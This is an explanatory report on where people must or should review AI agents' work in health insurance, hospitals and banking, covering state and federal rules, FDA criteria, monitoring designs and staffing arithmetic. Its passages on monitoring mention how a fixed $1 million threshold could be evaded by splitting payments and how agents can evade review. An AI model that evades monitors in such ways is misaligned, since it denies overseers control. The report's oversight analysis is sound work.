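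| What the reviewer must consider | The treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | The clinical issues and the plan's terms of coverage | The same three things as in California |
| Disclosure | Written policies cover the use of AI. A denial gives the treating clinician the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible | The insurer tells the state where it uses AI and how people oversee it | A denial gives the patient and the treating clinician the reviewer's credentials and specialty |
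| Records and audit | State regulators may inspect the software | The insurer keeps audit logs and governance records | The state may audit AI policies, and insurers report the share of denials that AI aided |

California law is unclear about whether only a licensed professional may approve a request. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, which could include approvals. But that sentence refers back to a rule about denials and modifications, and the law elsewhere lets ordinary staff approve requests. An insurer that wants an AI agent to approve operations in California should ask the regulator first.

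All three laws also require the AI to consider the patient's own history and circumstances, where they apply, and not just group data. An agent that advises against the knee operation only because most patients of that age recover without one would not meet this requirement.

Washington's law lets physicians deny a prior authorization request, and it lets other licensed health professionals do so if the decision is within their scope of practice. The insurer in our example, where a nurse passes likely denials to a physician, may therefore be following its own policy rather than state law. The law's sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, described it more strictly in Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), saying that only physicians should have the power to deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm.

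Washington insurers must decide a standard electronic request within three calendar days, excluding holidays, and an urgent one within one day. If the agent spends most of that time searching records, the clinician may have only an hour left to read them. The insurer should set a time by which the agent must hand the case to the clinician, even if its search is unfinished.

KFF notes that these laws often don't cover administrative denials. For example, an agent might refuse the knee operation because the patient's cover ended last month, which takes no clinical judgement. A denial for "no evidence of physiotherapy" is harder to classify. It might look like a missing document, but the surgeon's notes may describe the same exercises in other words. The safest approach is to send a clinician every denial that depends on reading the medical record.

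### How many states have such laws

Digital Health Insights reports that KFF counted nine states with laws on AI in prior authorisation and claims review as of 28 April 2026. More states followed within weeks, and by July 2026 at least 13 had laws that limit or regulate AI in coverage decisions: Alabama, Arizona, California, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Maryland, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas, Utah and Washington. Some of these laws had not yet taken effect.

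RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) also lists 13 states, but it includes Connecticut and omits Minnesota, where Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* records a new law. Connecticut's inclusion is doubtful because the AI rules it announced in September 2026 were for state employees' health plans, and its comptroller wanted legislators to enact similar rules for all state-regulated plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). Some lists also include laws on downcoding, in which an insurer pays a claim at a lower rate than the doctor billed. These laws concern payment after treatment, so they don't determine whether the patient gets the operation.

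The laws differ most in how much they let AI contribute to a denial. Texas prohibits using AI to make adverse determinations, while Nebraska prohibits only using its output as the sole basis for them, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Georgia expressly lets AI take part in decisions, but a clinical peer must take part in the review before a denial, and the AI may not override that person's judgement.

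States also differ in what they require insurers to disclose, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Georgia doesn't explicitly require insurers to tell patients or doctors about AI. Iowa requires insurers to attest to the reviewer's qualifications, but only the doctor who made the request must receive the attestation. Utah requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to the state's insurance department and describe it on their websites. Maryland asks for quarterly reports on denials, including whether AI was involved, and its commissioner can investigate a sharp rise in denials, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026).

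An insurer that operates in several of these states could have a competent clinician decide every medical-necessity denial after considering the three things that California and Washington list, and vary only the notices and reports by state. This would be simpler than writing separate procedures for each state, which staff would probably mix up. The insurer would also have to record what the agent contributed to each case to report the share of denials that AI aided.

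### Patients outside the state laws

State law doesn't protect every patient. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. According to KFF, the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) exempts these self-insured plans from most state insurance law, and most workers with coverage through an employer are in one. The same insurer, using the same AI agent, might therefore need a clinician for one patient's denial but not for another's.

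ERISA does require a "full and fair" review of claims. The Department of Labor has not explained what that means for AI, but it has pursued one administrator for denying claims in bulk without assessing each one for medical necessity. The settlement set up a fund for the patients. Federal claims rules also require the plan to consult a suitable health care professional when a patient appeals a denial based on medical judgement. A clinician would look at the knee case, but only if the patient appealed.

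In 2025, many insurers voluntarily promised to have medical professionals review all clinical denials. A year later, some insurers did not sign the updated promise (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026, *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*).

Federal regulations from 2023 require insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older and disabled people, to decide medical necessity from the patient's individual circumstances. A physician or other appropriate professional must review a denial before the insurer issues it. Guidance from 2024 confirmed that an algorithm may assist with these decisions. For example, if software predicts that a patient will need 14 days in a nursing home after surgery, the insurer can't stop paying on day 15 just because of that prediction, and has to look at how well the patient can walk. The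 government proposed further rules on bias in AI but did not adopt them. In managed care plans under Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make denials, and the rules don't mention AI.

The government is testing AI reviews in traditional Medicare, which has required little prior authorisation. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to review requests for selected treatments, including arthroscopic (keyhole) surgery for knee arthritis. A doctor may skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. Only a licensed clinician may recommend against payment.

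The companies receive a share of the money that Medicare saves, so they gain when they refuse care. A clinician's review can counter this incentive only if the clinician's pay and workload don't depend on the number of refusals. Manatt Health reports that the agency in charge found that one company, Vertix Health, was not meeting the 72-hour limit for decisions. The Government Accountability Office concluded in May that the WISeR model was a rule, which the agency should have sent to Congress before it took effect. A House committee voted in June to cut off the model's funding, but a Senate attempt to repeal it failed in July.

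### Federal moves against state AI laws

The Trump administration wants to limit state regulation of AI, so it is uncertain whether the state laws will last. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge burdensome state AI laws and the Commerce Department to identify them by March 2026. By late July the Commerce Department had still not published its evaluation, according to Manatt Health, and the Justice Department had acted only once, in support of a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's general law on AI discrimination. Colorado then replaced that law with a narrower one. The governor signed Colorado's separate law on insurers in June, after that dispute.

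Congress could do more than the executive branch to override these state laws, but the main House draft would also leave them in place. For three years, it would block state laws on developing AI models, but it explicitly spares laws on how people use AI, which clearly include rules about who may deny a knee operation. The White House's proposals to Congress would override "cumbersome" state AI laws but keep general consumer protections. KFF considers it an open question how far federal law could displace the rules on insurers.

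NHeLP's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* warns that states may weaken their rules because they fear a legal challenge. Insurers must still follow the state laws until a court or Congress acts, so it would be a mistake to build an agent that denies care on its own in the hope that the federal government will make this legal.

### Why the laws cover denials and not approvals

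One reason to review only denials is that a patient who is wrongly denied treatment may live with pain for months or give up on treatment. Appeals correct only some of these mistakes. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the prior authorisation requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied, and the insurers at least partly reversed more than 80% of the appealed denials. The share of all denials that are wrong is probably lower, because people probably appeal the strongest cases, but many patients who would have won did not appeal.

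Insurers also have much more reason to look for wrong approvals, which they pay for, than for wrong denials. A legal duty to review denials therefore adds a check that insurers are least likely to create themselves. Because the duty doesn't cover approvals, a patient with a simple case and complete records can be approved in minutes instead of waiting for a physician to confirm the decision.

The main objection is that wrong approvals can also do harm. In 2002, a trial with 180 patients found that arthroscopic surgery for knee arthritis worked no better than a sham operation. A patient who has the surgery faces the risks of infection, blood clots and anaesthesia for little or no benefit, and other members pay for it through their premiums. The patient is unlikely to complain about an approval, so nobody may notice the mistake.

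Automatic approval can also change what doctors submit. If a surgeon's office learns that the insurer's agent approves any request containing the words "failed conservative treatment", it will probably soon put those words in every request. The office may also use an agent to write the requests, and the insurer could then be approving operations based on wording that software generated to get approval.

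The objection is a good reason for an insurer to do more than the law requires, but not to have a physician approve every request, because most requests are routine and a delay harms patients who need the treatment. The insurer could let the agent approve physiotherapy and scans, have a clinician check a sample of those approvals, and require sign-off for operations that are risky, irreversible or often unnecessary. Knee arthroscopy for arthritis would need sign-off whether the agent recommends approving or denying it.

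### Orders and prescriptions

The patient's own doctors work under state licensing law, and no state gives an AI agent an ordinary medical licence. Silverboard and colleagues report that in 2026 Delaware explicitly barred nonhuman entities from obtaining a licence as a nurse, physician or physician assistant.

Federal law allows pharmacists to dispense prescription drugs only when a licensed practitioner has prescribed them. An agent can choose a drug from the hospital's list, check it against the patient's allergies and kidney function, and prepare the prescription, but the practitioner has to authorise it. The rules are strictest for controlled substances such as opioids. An assistant may enter the details of an electronic prescription for these drugs, but the practitioner must sign it with two-factor authentication and may not lend the device or password to anyone. A hospital would break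 federal rules if it gave them to an agent to sign waiting prescriptions overnight.

The rules for orders inside a hospital are a little more flexible. Medicare's conditions for hospitals require a responsible practitioner to authenticate each order promptly, but hospitals may also use standing orders. These are protocols for nurses and other staff to follow, such as giving a flu vaccine to every patient who meets certain criteria. The medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders approve each protocol in advance and review it regularly. A practitioner still has to authenticate the order in the record, but can do so after the nurse has acted.

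Standing orders are a tempting model for agents, because doctors could approve a set of actions once and then let the software carry them out. But a nurse who gives the vaccine is also licensed and trained to notice that a patient has a fever or seems confused. An agent may see only the boxes on the form. A hospital could reasonably let an agent identify the patients who qualify and prepare the orders, and leave a nurse to start each one. (Utah is testing a more independent arrangement for prescription renewals under a special exemption.)

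Some of the strictest rules on AI in treatment concern psychotherapy. Manatt Health describes new laws in Colorado and Maine that let therapists use AI for administrative and supplementary work, but not to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. In both states, an agent may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews it. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but left its interpretation to a professional, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

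California adopted a broader rule, AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. An April draft would have prohibited clinical decisions based solely on decision-support software and required a professional to exercise independent judgement when approving a decision based on the software's output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The requirement was much weaker by July, according to a later analysis by the board. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can still exercise independent judgement when AI informs their care.

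The April version would have regulated each decision, whereas the final version mainly regulates working conditions. A hospital could violate the final version by giving doctors two minutes per patient and disciplining those who depart from the software's advice, even if a doctor signs everything. But the governor vetoed AB 2575, a bill on protecting clinicians who override such software. Doctors in California therefore have a legal claim to independent judgement but less protection than the legislature intended when they exercise it.

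### Notes that AI drafts and a clinician signs

Many doctors now use AI software that records and transcribes their conversations with patients, then drafts notes for the medical record. Medicare requires the person responsible for the service to authenticate each entry in a hospital record. Its signature guidance treats AI much like a human scribe, so the doctor who signs a note takes responsibility for its content.

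This signature is especially important because other people and systems rely on the note. Suppose the knee patient tells the surgeon they had two weeks of physiotherapy, but the software writes six, and the surgeon signs the note without noticing. The insurer's agent then finds the six weeks its criteria require and approves the operation. Both agents followed their instructions, but the insurer's decision is based on false evidence. Only the surgeon and the patient could have caught the mistake.

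Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. If the patient mentioned a blood thinner and the draft note leaves it out, nothing on the screen looks wrong. A surgeon who reads the draft straight after the appointment may remember the drug, but one who signs thirty notes at nine in the evening probably won't. The hospital could have the software produce a separate list of the medicines, allergies and test results it detected in the conversation, so that the surgeon can compare the list with the note.

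Louisiana and Rhode Island now require providers to tell patients when AI records or documents a visit, and Colorado requires written consent before AI records or transcribes a psychotherapy session, according to Manatt Health. Since 2025, California has required a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, with instructions for reaching a person. A message doesn't need the disclaimer if a licensed provider has read and reviewed it, so a clinic can either review a message or label it.

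An Indiana law in force since July 2026 bars providers from using AI to submit insurance claims unless the provider or someone else who helped prepare the claim reviews it. It also bars insurers from using AI alone to downcode a claim. If an agent in Indiana turns the surgeon's note into a claim, a person must therefore review the claim, even if the surgeon has already signed the note.

### The FDA's test for decision-support software

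A hospital also has to know whether its software is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and a developer usually needs its permission to sell one that carries more than a low risk. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition. The software has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
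2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as the patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

An agent that reads the knee patient's notes and suggests more physiotherapy could meet all four conditions if it shows the surgeon the guideline it used, the relevant lines of the record and any missing information. It fails the first condition if it examines the knee scan itself, and the third if it sends the advice directly to the patient.

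The fourth condition is the hardest for a language model to meet, because its stated reasons may not be the real ones. But the surgeon can check whether the agent has described the guideline accurately and whether the guideline fits this patient. The FDA recommends describing the software's purpose, data, logic and test results in plain language, so that the professional can judge the recommendation. An agent that writes only "physiotherapy recommended, 87% confidence" gives the surgeon almost nothing to check.

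The FDA revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers no longer have to add poor alternatives to a good recommendation, which makes decision support simpler to design but gives clinicians less to compare. The FDA still doubts that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation when they must act immediately, for instance when software warns that a patient is about to stop breathing.

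The guidance is not binding, but the four conditions are set by statute. They concern what the software enables a clinician to do, so a developer can satisfy them even if the clinician accepts every suggestion without reading it. Congress also excluded administrative software from device regulation, so software that handles insurance claims is generally not covered. KFF notes that some people want the FDA to review insurers' algorithms the way it reviews devices.

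### Devices that reach a finding without a clinician

The FDA can also allow software to work without a clinician's review. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and doesn't need a clinician to interpret them. A nurse or assistant in an ordinary clinic takes the pictures, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

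The FDA based this decision on a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild damage and 89.5% of those without it. At those rates, in a group of 1,000 patients of whom 100 had such damage, it would miss about 13 and wrongly refer about 95. The specialist would discover the wrong referrals, but nobody would look again at the 13 missed patients until their next test, unless they developed symptoms. As with an insurer's automatic approvals, nobody reviews the results that call for no further action.

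Developers can get such permission more easily if the task is narrow. IDx-DR checks one kind of image for one disease, and researchers can compare its results with those of experts. They have no comparable list of right answers for an agent that reads a whole medical record and may recommend anything from a blood test to surgery.

In June 2026 the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for software that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their medication doses. Manatt Health describes it as the first cleared device in which a language model interacts directly with patients. The clinician sets limits for each patient in advance, and the software can then change doses within those limits without the clinician approving each change. This is safe only if the limits are right and the software can detect when a patient's condition makes them unsuitable.

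### How a hospital approves a tool

A tool with FDA permission may still work poorly on a hospital's own patients, and many tools need no permission. Hospitals therefore need a procedure like the one banks use before deploying a model. The best-known general advice comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. Their September 2025 guidance has seven parts: policies and governance, privacy and transparency, data security, continuous quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and training.

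The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can't lose its accreditation just for ignoring it. The two organisations planned to follow it with playbooks and a voluntary certification. But accreditation standards often start as good practice, and a hospital with no record of its AI tools would find it hard to catch up if the guidance became a requirement.

A hospital might apply the guidance to note-drafting software as follows:

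1. A clinical department requests the tool and names a doctor who will be responsible for it.
2. A committee that includes doctors, nurses, lawyers, security staff and data specialists rates the risk. Drafting a note is less risky than suggesting a dose, but the rating also depends on who will use the note.
3. The hospital tests the tool on its own patients, including people with strong accents and those who need an interpreter. Clinicians compare the drafts with recordings of the visits.
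4. A few volunteers use the tool for some weeks and record every correction they make.
5. The committee approves the tool for particular departments and uses, and sets the error rate at which it will suspend the tool.
6. Staff continue to check a sample of notes, and report errors that could have harmed a patient.

The local test is the step hospitals are most likely to skip, especially if the tool comes with their records system. They shouldn't, because even a widely used model can perform poorly on their patients. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported that one such model, which warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), missed 67% of the patients with sepsis at their hospital, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. In a 2023 national survey, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and only 61% of those had checked the models' accuracy on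 their own data.

Hospitals in California will have more information for these tests from January 2027, when SB 503 requires developers to describe the data behind their decision-support systems, how they evaluated the systems and any known risk of bias, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify systems that could produce biased results, and take reasonable steps to reduce the harm. Reed Smith expects hospitals to welcome the documents because developers have generally been unwilling to provide them.

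A new use needs its own approval, as with a bank's agent. For example, the vendor might add a feature that turns the surgeon's spoken plan into draft orders. The surgeon still has to sign them, but a misheard dose can now reach the pharmacy within minutes.

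## Deciding where people review and what it costs

The law requires only some of the approvals in a workflow, and the firm must decide where to put the rest. With too few, an agent's mistakes reach customers and patients, but too many make reviewers the slowest part of the process and eliminate most of the expected savings. A firm can choose a kind of review for each step in its process record and add up the hours before building anything.

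### Marking up the process record

The firm first marks every step that the law reserves for a person, such as a medical-necessity denial in California, and writes the rule beside it. It does the same for human approvals it has promised customers by contract. A person must sign off on every case at these steps, however well the agent performs.

It then asks four questions about each remaining step:

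- How much harm would follow if the agent got it wrong and nobody noticed?
- Could the firm undo the mistake, and would it find out in time?
- How many cases a day go through the step?
- How long would a competent person need to check the agent's output, compared with doing the work from scratch?

The OCC's framework for examiners also mentions consequences, reversibility and volume. Ease of checking deserves equal weight because it determines how much work a review takes. *高盛的“AI实战”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports a podcast interview with Chris Churchman, who runs Goldman Sachs's Marquee platform for institutional clients. He explained that if 90% of the facts in a draft are right but the reader doesn't know which, the reader has to check them all, and the time saved on writing goes into checking. Goldman therefore wants its internal research tool to link every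 important statement to the research or calculation behind it.

Other outputs need almost no human time. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told American Banker that if an agent extracts a settlement amount, a program can compare it with the ledger entry.

The firm should rate the risk of each possible result of a step separately. When an agent screens names against a sanctions list, wrongly answering "this is a different person" can let a sanctioned owner into the bank, while answering "this may be the same person" only sends the case to an analyst.

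### Choosing the kind of review

The ratings suggest a default for each result.

| Rating | Review |
|---|---|
| Serious, hard to undo, and a person can check it | Sign-off on every case |
| Serious mainly in cases that a fixed rule can identify | Sign-off on those exceptions, and a sample of the rest |
| Easy to undo, with many cases | Sampling afterwards |
| Harm can build up quickly across many cases | Live monitoring, in addition to any other review |
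| Serious, but very hard to check | People keep the step until the agent can supply evidence that makes checking easier |

When people sign off only on exceptions, the trigger determines which cases they see. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents. In some of these teams, a second language model scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The sample is essential because the second model can be confident in a response even when the agent has misread a document.

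Fixed triggers are more predictable. Fortune (2026) describes a rush in early 2026 to standardise protocols that require human authentication for transactions over $1 million. But an agent could make twenty payments of $900,000 without triggering authentication, so a bank also needs a limit on the daily total.

Checking a sample of decisions afterwards finds patterns of error but lets individual mistakes through. Suppose an agent clears 400 name matches a day and gets 1% of them wrong. An analyst who rechecks 20 a day will find one wrong clearance about every five days, and by then the agent will have made about 20. Missing that many mistakes may be acceptable when they are misfiled documents, but not when one of them could clear a sanctioned owner.

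Live monitoring can catch things that never appear in the output, such as an agent opening another customer's file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents as they run, because people can't reliably catch errors by reviewing outputs alone and thorough testing is too expensive for most organisations. However, Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent's unexpected actions may be hard to spot in real time and that the problems can compound if it continues. Live monitoring therefore needs automatic limits as well. For instance, software could pause an agent that sends more than 50 document requests in an hour until a person decides whether to restart it.

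Many firms limit how many steps agents take on their own. Of 60 deployed agents in a survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and nearly half ran for fewer than five.

### The bank's customer check, step by step

No general US rule requires a person to approve an ordinary business account. UK and EU law do require senior management to approve a customer whose owner is a "politically exposed person", such as a government minister or a minister's spouse, so a bank there would mark those cases first. For the importer and other ordinary applicants, the bank might place its reviews like this:

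| Step and result | If the agent is wrong | Volume and ease of checking | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishes the company's identity | Staff can usually correct a wrong detail before the account opens | Every application. Software can compare the details with the registry | Sign-off on mismatches and unreadable documents, and a sample of the rest |
| Traces the owners | Nobody screens an owner the agent has missed | Every application. Hard to check, because a missing owner leaves no mark on the file | Sign-off on exceptions: any holding company or trust, or shares that don't add up to 100%. An analyst retraces a sample of the others |
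| Clears a name match | The bank may deal with a sanctioned person, and money may leave before it notices | Often several per application. A few minutes each | Sign-off on every clearance, unless software can confirm that it meets a written rule |
| Reports a possible true match | The customer waits longer | Few cases | An analyst takes over |
| Drafts the risk rating | If the rating is too low, the bank skips its deeper checks | Every application. Quick to check if the agent gives its reasons | Sign-off on every case, together with the final decision |
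| Asks the customer for more information | The customer sends a document nobody needed | Many cases. Easy to check | Sampling afterwards, with live monitoring of the number of requests |
| Recommends accepting the customer and records the reasons | The bank can close the account but may not recover the money | Most applications. The approver needs the evidence from every earlier step | Sign-off on every case, by the compliance manager if the risk is high |
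| Recommends refusing the customer and records the reasons | A sound business loses its account, and the bank may never learn of the mistake | Few cases | Sign-off on every case |

The process record already has a written rule for clearing name matches by year of birth and birthplace. An ordinary program can apply it, so analysts need to review only the clearances that depend on the agent's judgement.

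Ownership is the step where human review is hardest to place. An analyst who looks at a diagram of two owners can confirm that both exist but can't rule out a third, so the analyst has to retrace the sampled cases without seeing the agent's answer. Ownership exceptions need review before screening starts, because if an analyst finds a missing owner only at the final decision, someone has to repeat the screening and the rating. In the invented log of 100 cases, staff went back from screening to ownership in 13. The bank could make any such return an exception too.

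This arrangement is cautious, since a person still makes the decision on every account. It saves time because analysts no longer collect documents, copy details or sort the obvious name matches, and they can do several of the remaining checks in one sitting.

### Counting the staff hours

A health insurer can use simple arithmetic to estimate what its reviews would cost. Suppose it receives 1,000 treatment requests a day and staff now spend 30 minutes on each. These figures and the others below are invented.

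| Arrangement | Calculation | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Staff do everything | 1,000 × 30 minutes | 500 |
| The agent prepares every file and a clinician reviews each one | 1,000 × 6 minutes | 100 |
| The agent approves 70% alone and clinicians decide the other 30% | 300 × 10 minutes | 50 |

If a clinician spends six minutes reviewing every file, labour falls fivefold at most. A faster or cheaper agent can't reduce those six minutes of human time. If the agent approves 70% of files alone, clinicians need longer for each of the remaining 30% because the simple files are gone. That 30% would have to include all the likely denials that state law reserves for clinicians.

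Having the agent prepare the files saves 400 hours, while letting it approve requests saves only another 50. The insurer would get almost 90% of the savings without letting the agent decide anything. This is a strong reason to start with preparation, even if the law allows more. An insurer that does let the agent approve requests should set aside some hours for sampling. Checking 5% of the 700 automatic approvals at six minutes each would take 3.5 hours, a small part of the 50 hours saved.

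Mistakes add more time. If clinicians send back one prepared file in ten and staff spend the full 30 minutes redoing it, that adds 50 hours. This brings the total to 150 hours, about a third of the original labour. If clinicians don't trust the agent's summaries and reread the records themselves, a six-minute review could easily take 20 minutes, and the insurer would need 333 hours.

Clinicians' time also costs more than administrators' time. Suppose an administrator paid $30 an hour did 25 of the original 30 minutes, and a clinician paid $90 an hour did the other five. The old process would cost $20,000 a day. The new one uses 100 hours of clinicians' time, which costs $9,000, so the insurer's labour bill falls by 55%, although its hours fall by 80%. The insurer could save more by having administrators check simple facts, such as whether the plan covers the patient, and leaving medical questions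 to clinicians.

The calculation leaves out the cost of running the agent. Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues considered this negligible compared with the cost of experts such as medical professionals. Building and testing an agent can cost much more than running it. One of the teams, whose agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, spent months collecting and labelling data because no suitable public data existed.

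### How long files wait for a reviewer

An insurer could have enough clinicians on average and still keep patients waiting, because requests don't arrive evenly. The simplest waiting-line formula shows how quickly this becomes a problem:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of files one reviewer can clear per hour, and arrivals is the average number that come in per hour. The result is in hours and includes the wait and the review. At six minutes a file, a reviewer can clear ten an hour.

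| Files arriving per hour | Calculation | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 / (10 − 8) | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 1 / (10 − 9) | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 1 / (10 − 9.5) | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 1 / (10 − 9.9) | 10 hours |

Going from 8 to 9.5 files an hour adds 19% to the work but makes each file take four times as long to get through review. A reviewer who is free at ten o'clock can't use that time to read files that arrive at eleven, so unused capacity is lost, while every burst of arrivals adds to the queue. Leaving a clinician idle for a fifth of the day keeps the queue short, though a manager may be tempted to fill that time.

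The formula assumes one reviewer and one queue. Files arrive at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The reviewer takes files in order, nobody withdraws a request, and the process runs long enough to reach a steady state. The average arrival rate has to stay below the reviewer's capacity, or the queue grows without limit.

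Real queues can be shorter or longer than the formula predicts. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average time at 9.5 files an hour would be about one hour instead of two. A queue that starts empty each morning would also usually be shorter than predicted, because a long one doesn't have time to build up. But agents can make arrivals much less even. If an agent works overnight and delivers 80 files at nine in the morning, a reviewer clearing ten an hour finishes the last one after eight hours, and the average file takes about four. If the same 80 files had arrived at random over a ten-hour day, or eight an hour, the formula would give an average of half an hour. The insurer could avoid the morning pile by having the agent release files as it finishes them.

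Sharing a queue also helps. If two clinicians each receive 9.5 files an hour in separate queues, a file takes an average of two hours to get through review, including waiting time. With one shared queue, the average falls to about one hour, because neither clinician sits idle while the other has a backlog. Both must be competent to review the same cases, so a knee specialist and a psychiatrist would gain little from sharing. Urgent requests need to go to the front whether or not the queue is shared.

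Managers can also shorten a queue by telling reviewers to spend four minutes on a file instead of six, but reviewers may then miss more mistakes.

### What named firms have reported

The fivefold saving is theoretical, and few firms have published measurements to compare with it. Mousavizadeh and Ayles wrote in *Why agentic is so hard* (June 2025) that banks were "overpromising and underdelivering" on agents. Even BNY and Capital One, which had launched some agents, kept people in the loop at every step.

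Goldman Sachs keeps people in the loop with its onboarding and accounting agents. Argenti, the chief information officer, told American Banker that the same group of people can handle five to ten times the cases. For our insurer, that would mean cutting average staff time per request from 30 minutes to between three and six, which is possible only if people review very quickly or skip some cases. Argenti's estimate is best read as an ambition. In February 2026 he had described the work as "in the early stages" and given no launch date, according to OODA Loop. AI News reports that the bank's tests showed shorter times for onboarding and reconciliation, but that the bank had not shared specific figures.

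ING told S&P Global (2025) that it approves 65% of its unsecured consumer loans in the Netherlands within five minutes, after a project that began about three years earlier. Its share of that market rose from 9% to over 25%. The approval speed is a measured outcome, but it is weak evidence about agents because ING's agent project, for mortgages, was still only planned for 2026. ING intended that project to automate data collection and credit checks and leave personal advice to people.

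Other deployments come with less evidence:

| Organisation | What the system does | Who approves or takes over | What the organisation has reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorganChase, "Ask David" | Answers financial advisers' questions about investments | It brings in a human expert when its confidence in part of an answer is low | Answers in seconds to questions that advisers used to pass to another team |
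| ANZ, "Amie" | Answers bankers' questions about clients and points out trends | The banker decides what to use | In a pilot, answers in seconds instead of minutes |
| BBVA, "Financial Coach" | Draws up customers' financial plans and sets money aside on its own | The customer sets the tool up, and it then acts alone | No results of its own yet |
| Allianz, in Australia | Processes small claims for spoiled food | A claims employee makes the final decision | Processing and settlement time down by 80% |

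Mousavizadeh and Ayles describe the three banks' systems. Speed is the easiest thing to measure, and none of these results shows how often the answers were right. BBVA also says that customers who used its other AI tools for managing money were 40% less likely to leave, but they may have been more loyal to begin with, so the tools may not be why they stayed. Global Finance's *AI In Finance* describes another BBVA system, an assistant in Peru called Blue Buddy that finds answers in the bank's manuals and regulations, but gives no measurements.

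Published results from health care agents are even scarcer. Humana and Ochsner's system for preparing prior authorisation requests is still a pilot. The insurance agent in Pan and colleagues' interviews looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in a fixed order. Nurses work with it, and the team learns about mistakes only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. The researchers didn't name the organisation or give an error rate.

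There is better evidence for simpler software that drafts doctors' notes. In a randomised trial at UCLA Health, published in 2025, 238 doctors used one of two such tools or neither. One tool cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10% compared with the group without a tool, while the other made no clear difference. Doctors still had to read and correct each draft before signing it. These results suggest that a machine's first draft may not remove most of the work.

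The larger claims about adoption need similar caution. Alexander and Xiao note that there is no established way to measure banks' return on investment in agents. Only 39% of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey had been compared with existing software or human work, so most teams had no clear baseline. In *What people miss about AI and ROI*, Mousavizadeh and Ayles defend the banks against an MIT group's claim that 95% of businesses were failing to get returns from generative AI. They consider six months too short to judge and expect banks' returns to take years. That is reasonable, but it also means that six months is too soon for a bank to announce success.

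### What limits automation most

If human sign-off were the main obstacle, firms that use AI should say so. The largest recent survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which covers 628 organisations, including 203 financial technology firms, 149 traditional financial institutions, AI vendors and regulators. It ran from October 2025 to January 2026, according to Digital Today. The 344 financial firms that answered a question about obstacles to adopting AI could choose more than one:

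| Obstacle | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Finding people with AI skills | 41% |
| Availability and quality of data | 40% |
| Money and other resources | 29% |
| Technology and infrastructure | 28% |
| Measuring the impact and return | 24% |
| Regulation and law | 23% |

Human approval isn't among these six, though it may explain some of the answers about regulation. The question was about AI in general. Slightly more than half of the financial firms said they were using agents, but 29% were only piloting them and 23% had gone further. Those shares depend on what each firm calls an agent, and one source in Global Finance's article describes "a fine line" between simple automation and actual agents.

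When Pan and colleagues asked developers to rank their challenges, 38% ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability and speed, as the greatest. Compliance and user trust came first for 17%, and transparency and governance for 3%. Only 29 people answered, so each person accounts for more than three percentage points, and the researchers recruited mainly through their own networks and events. A compliance officer might also have ranked the challenges differently, since developers see technical faults every day.

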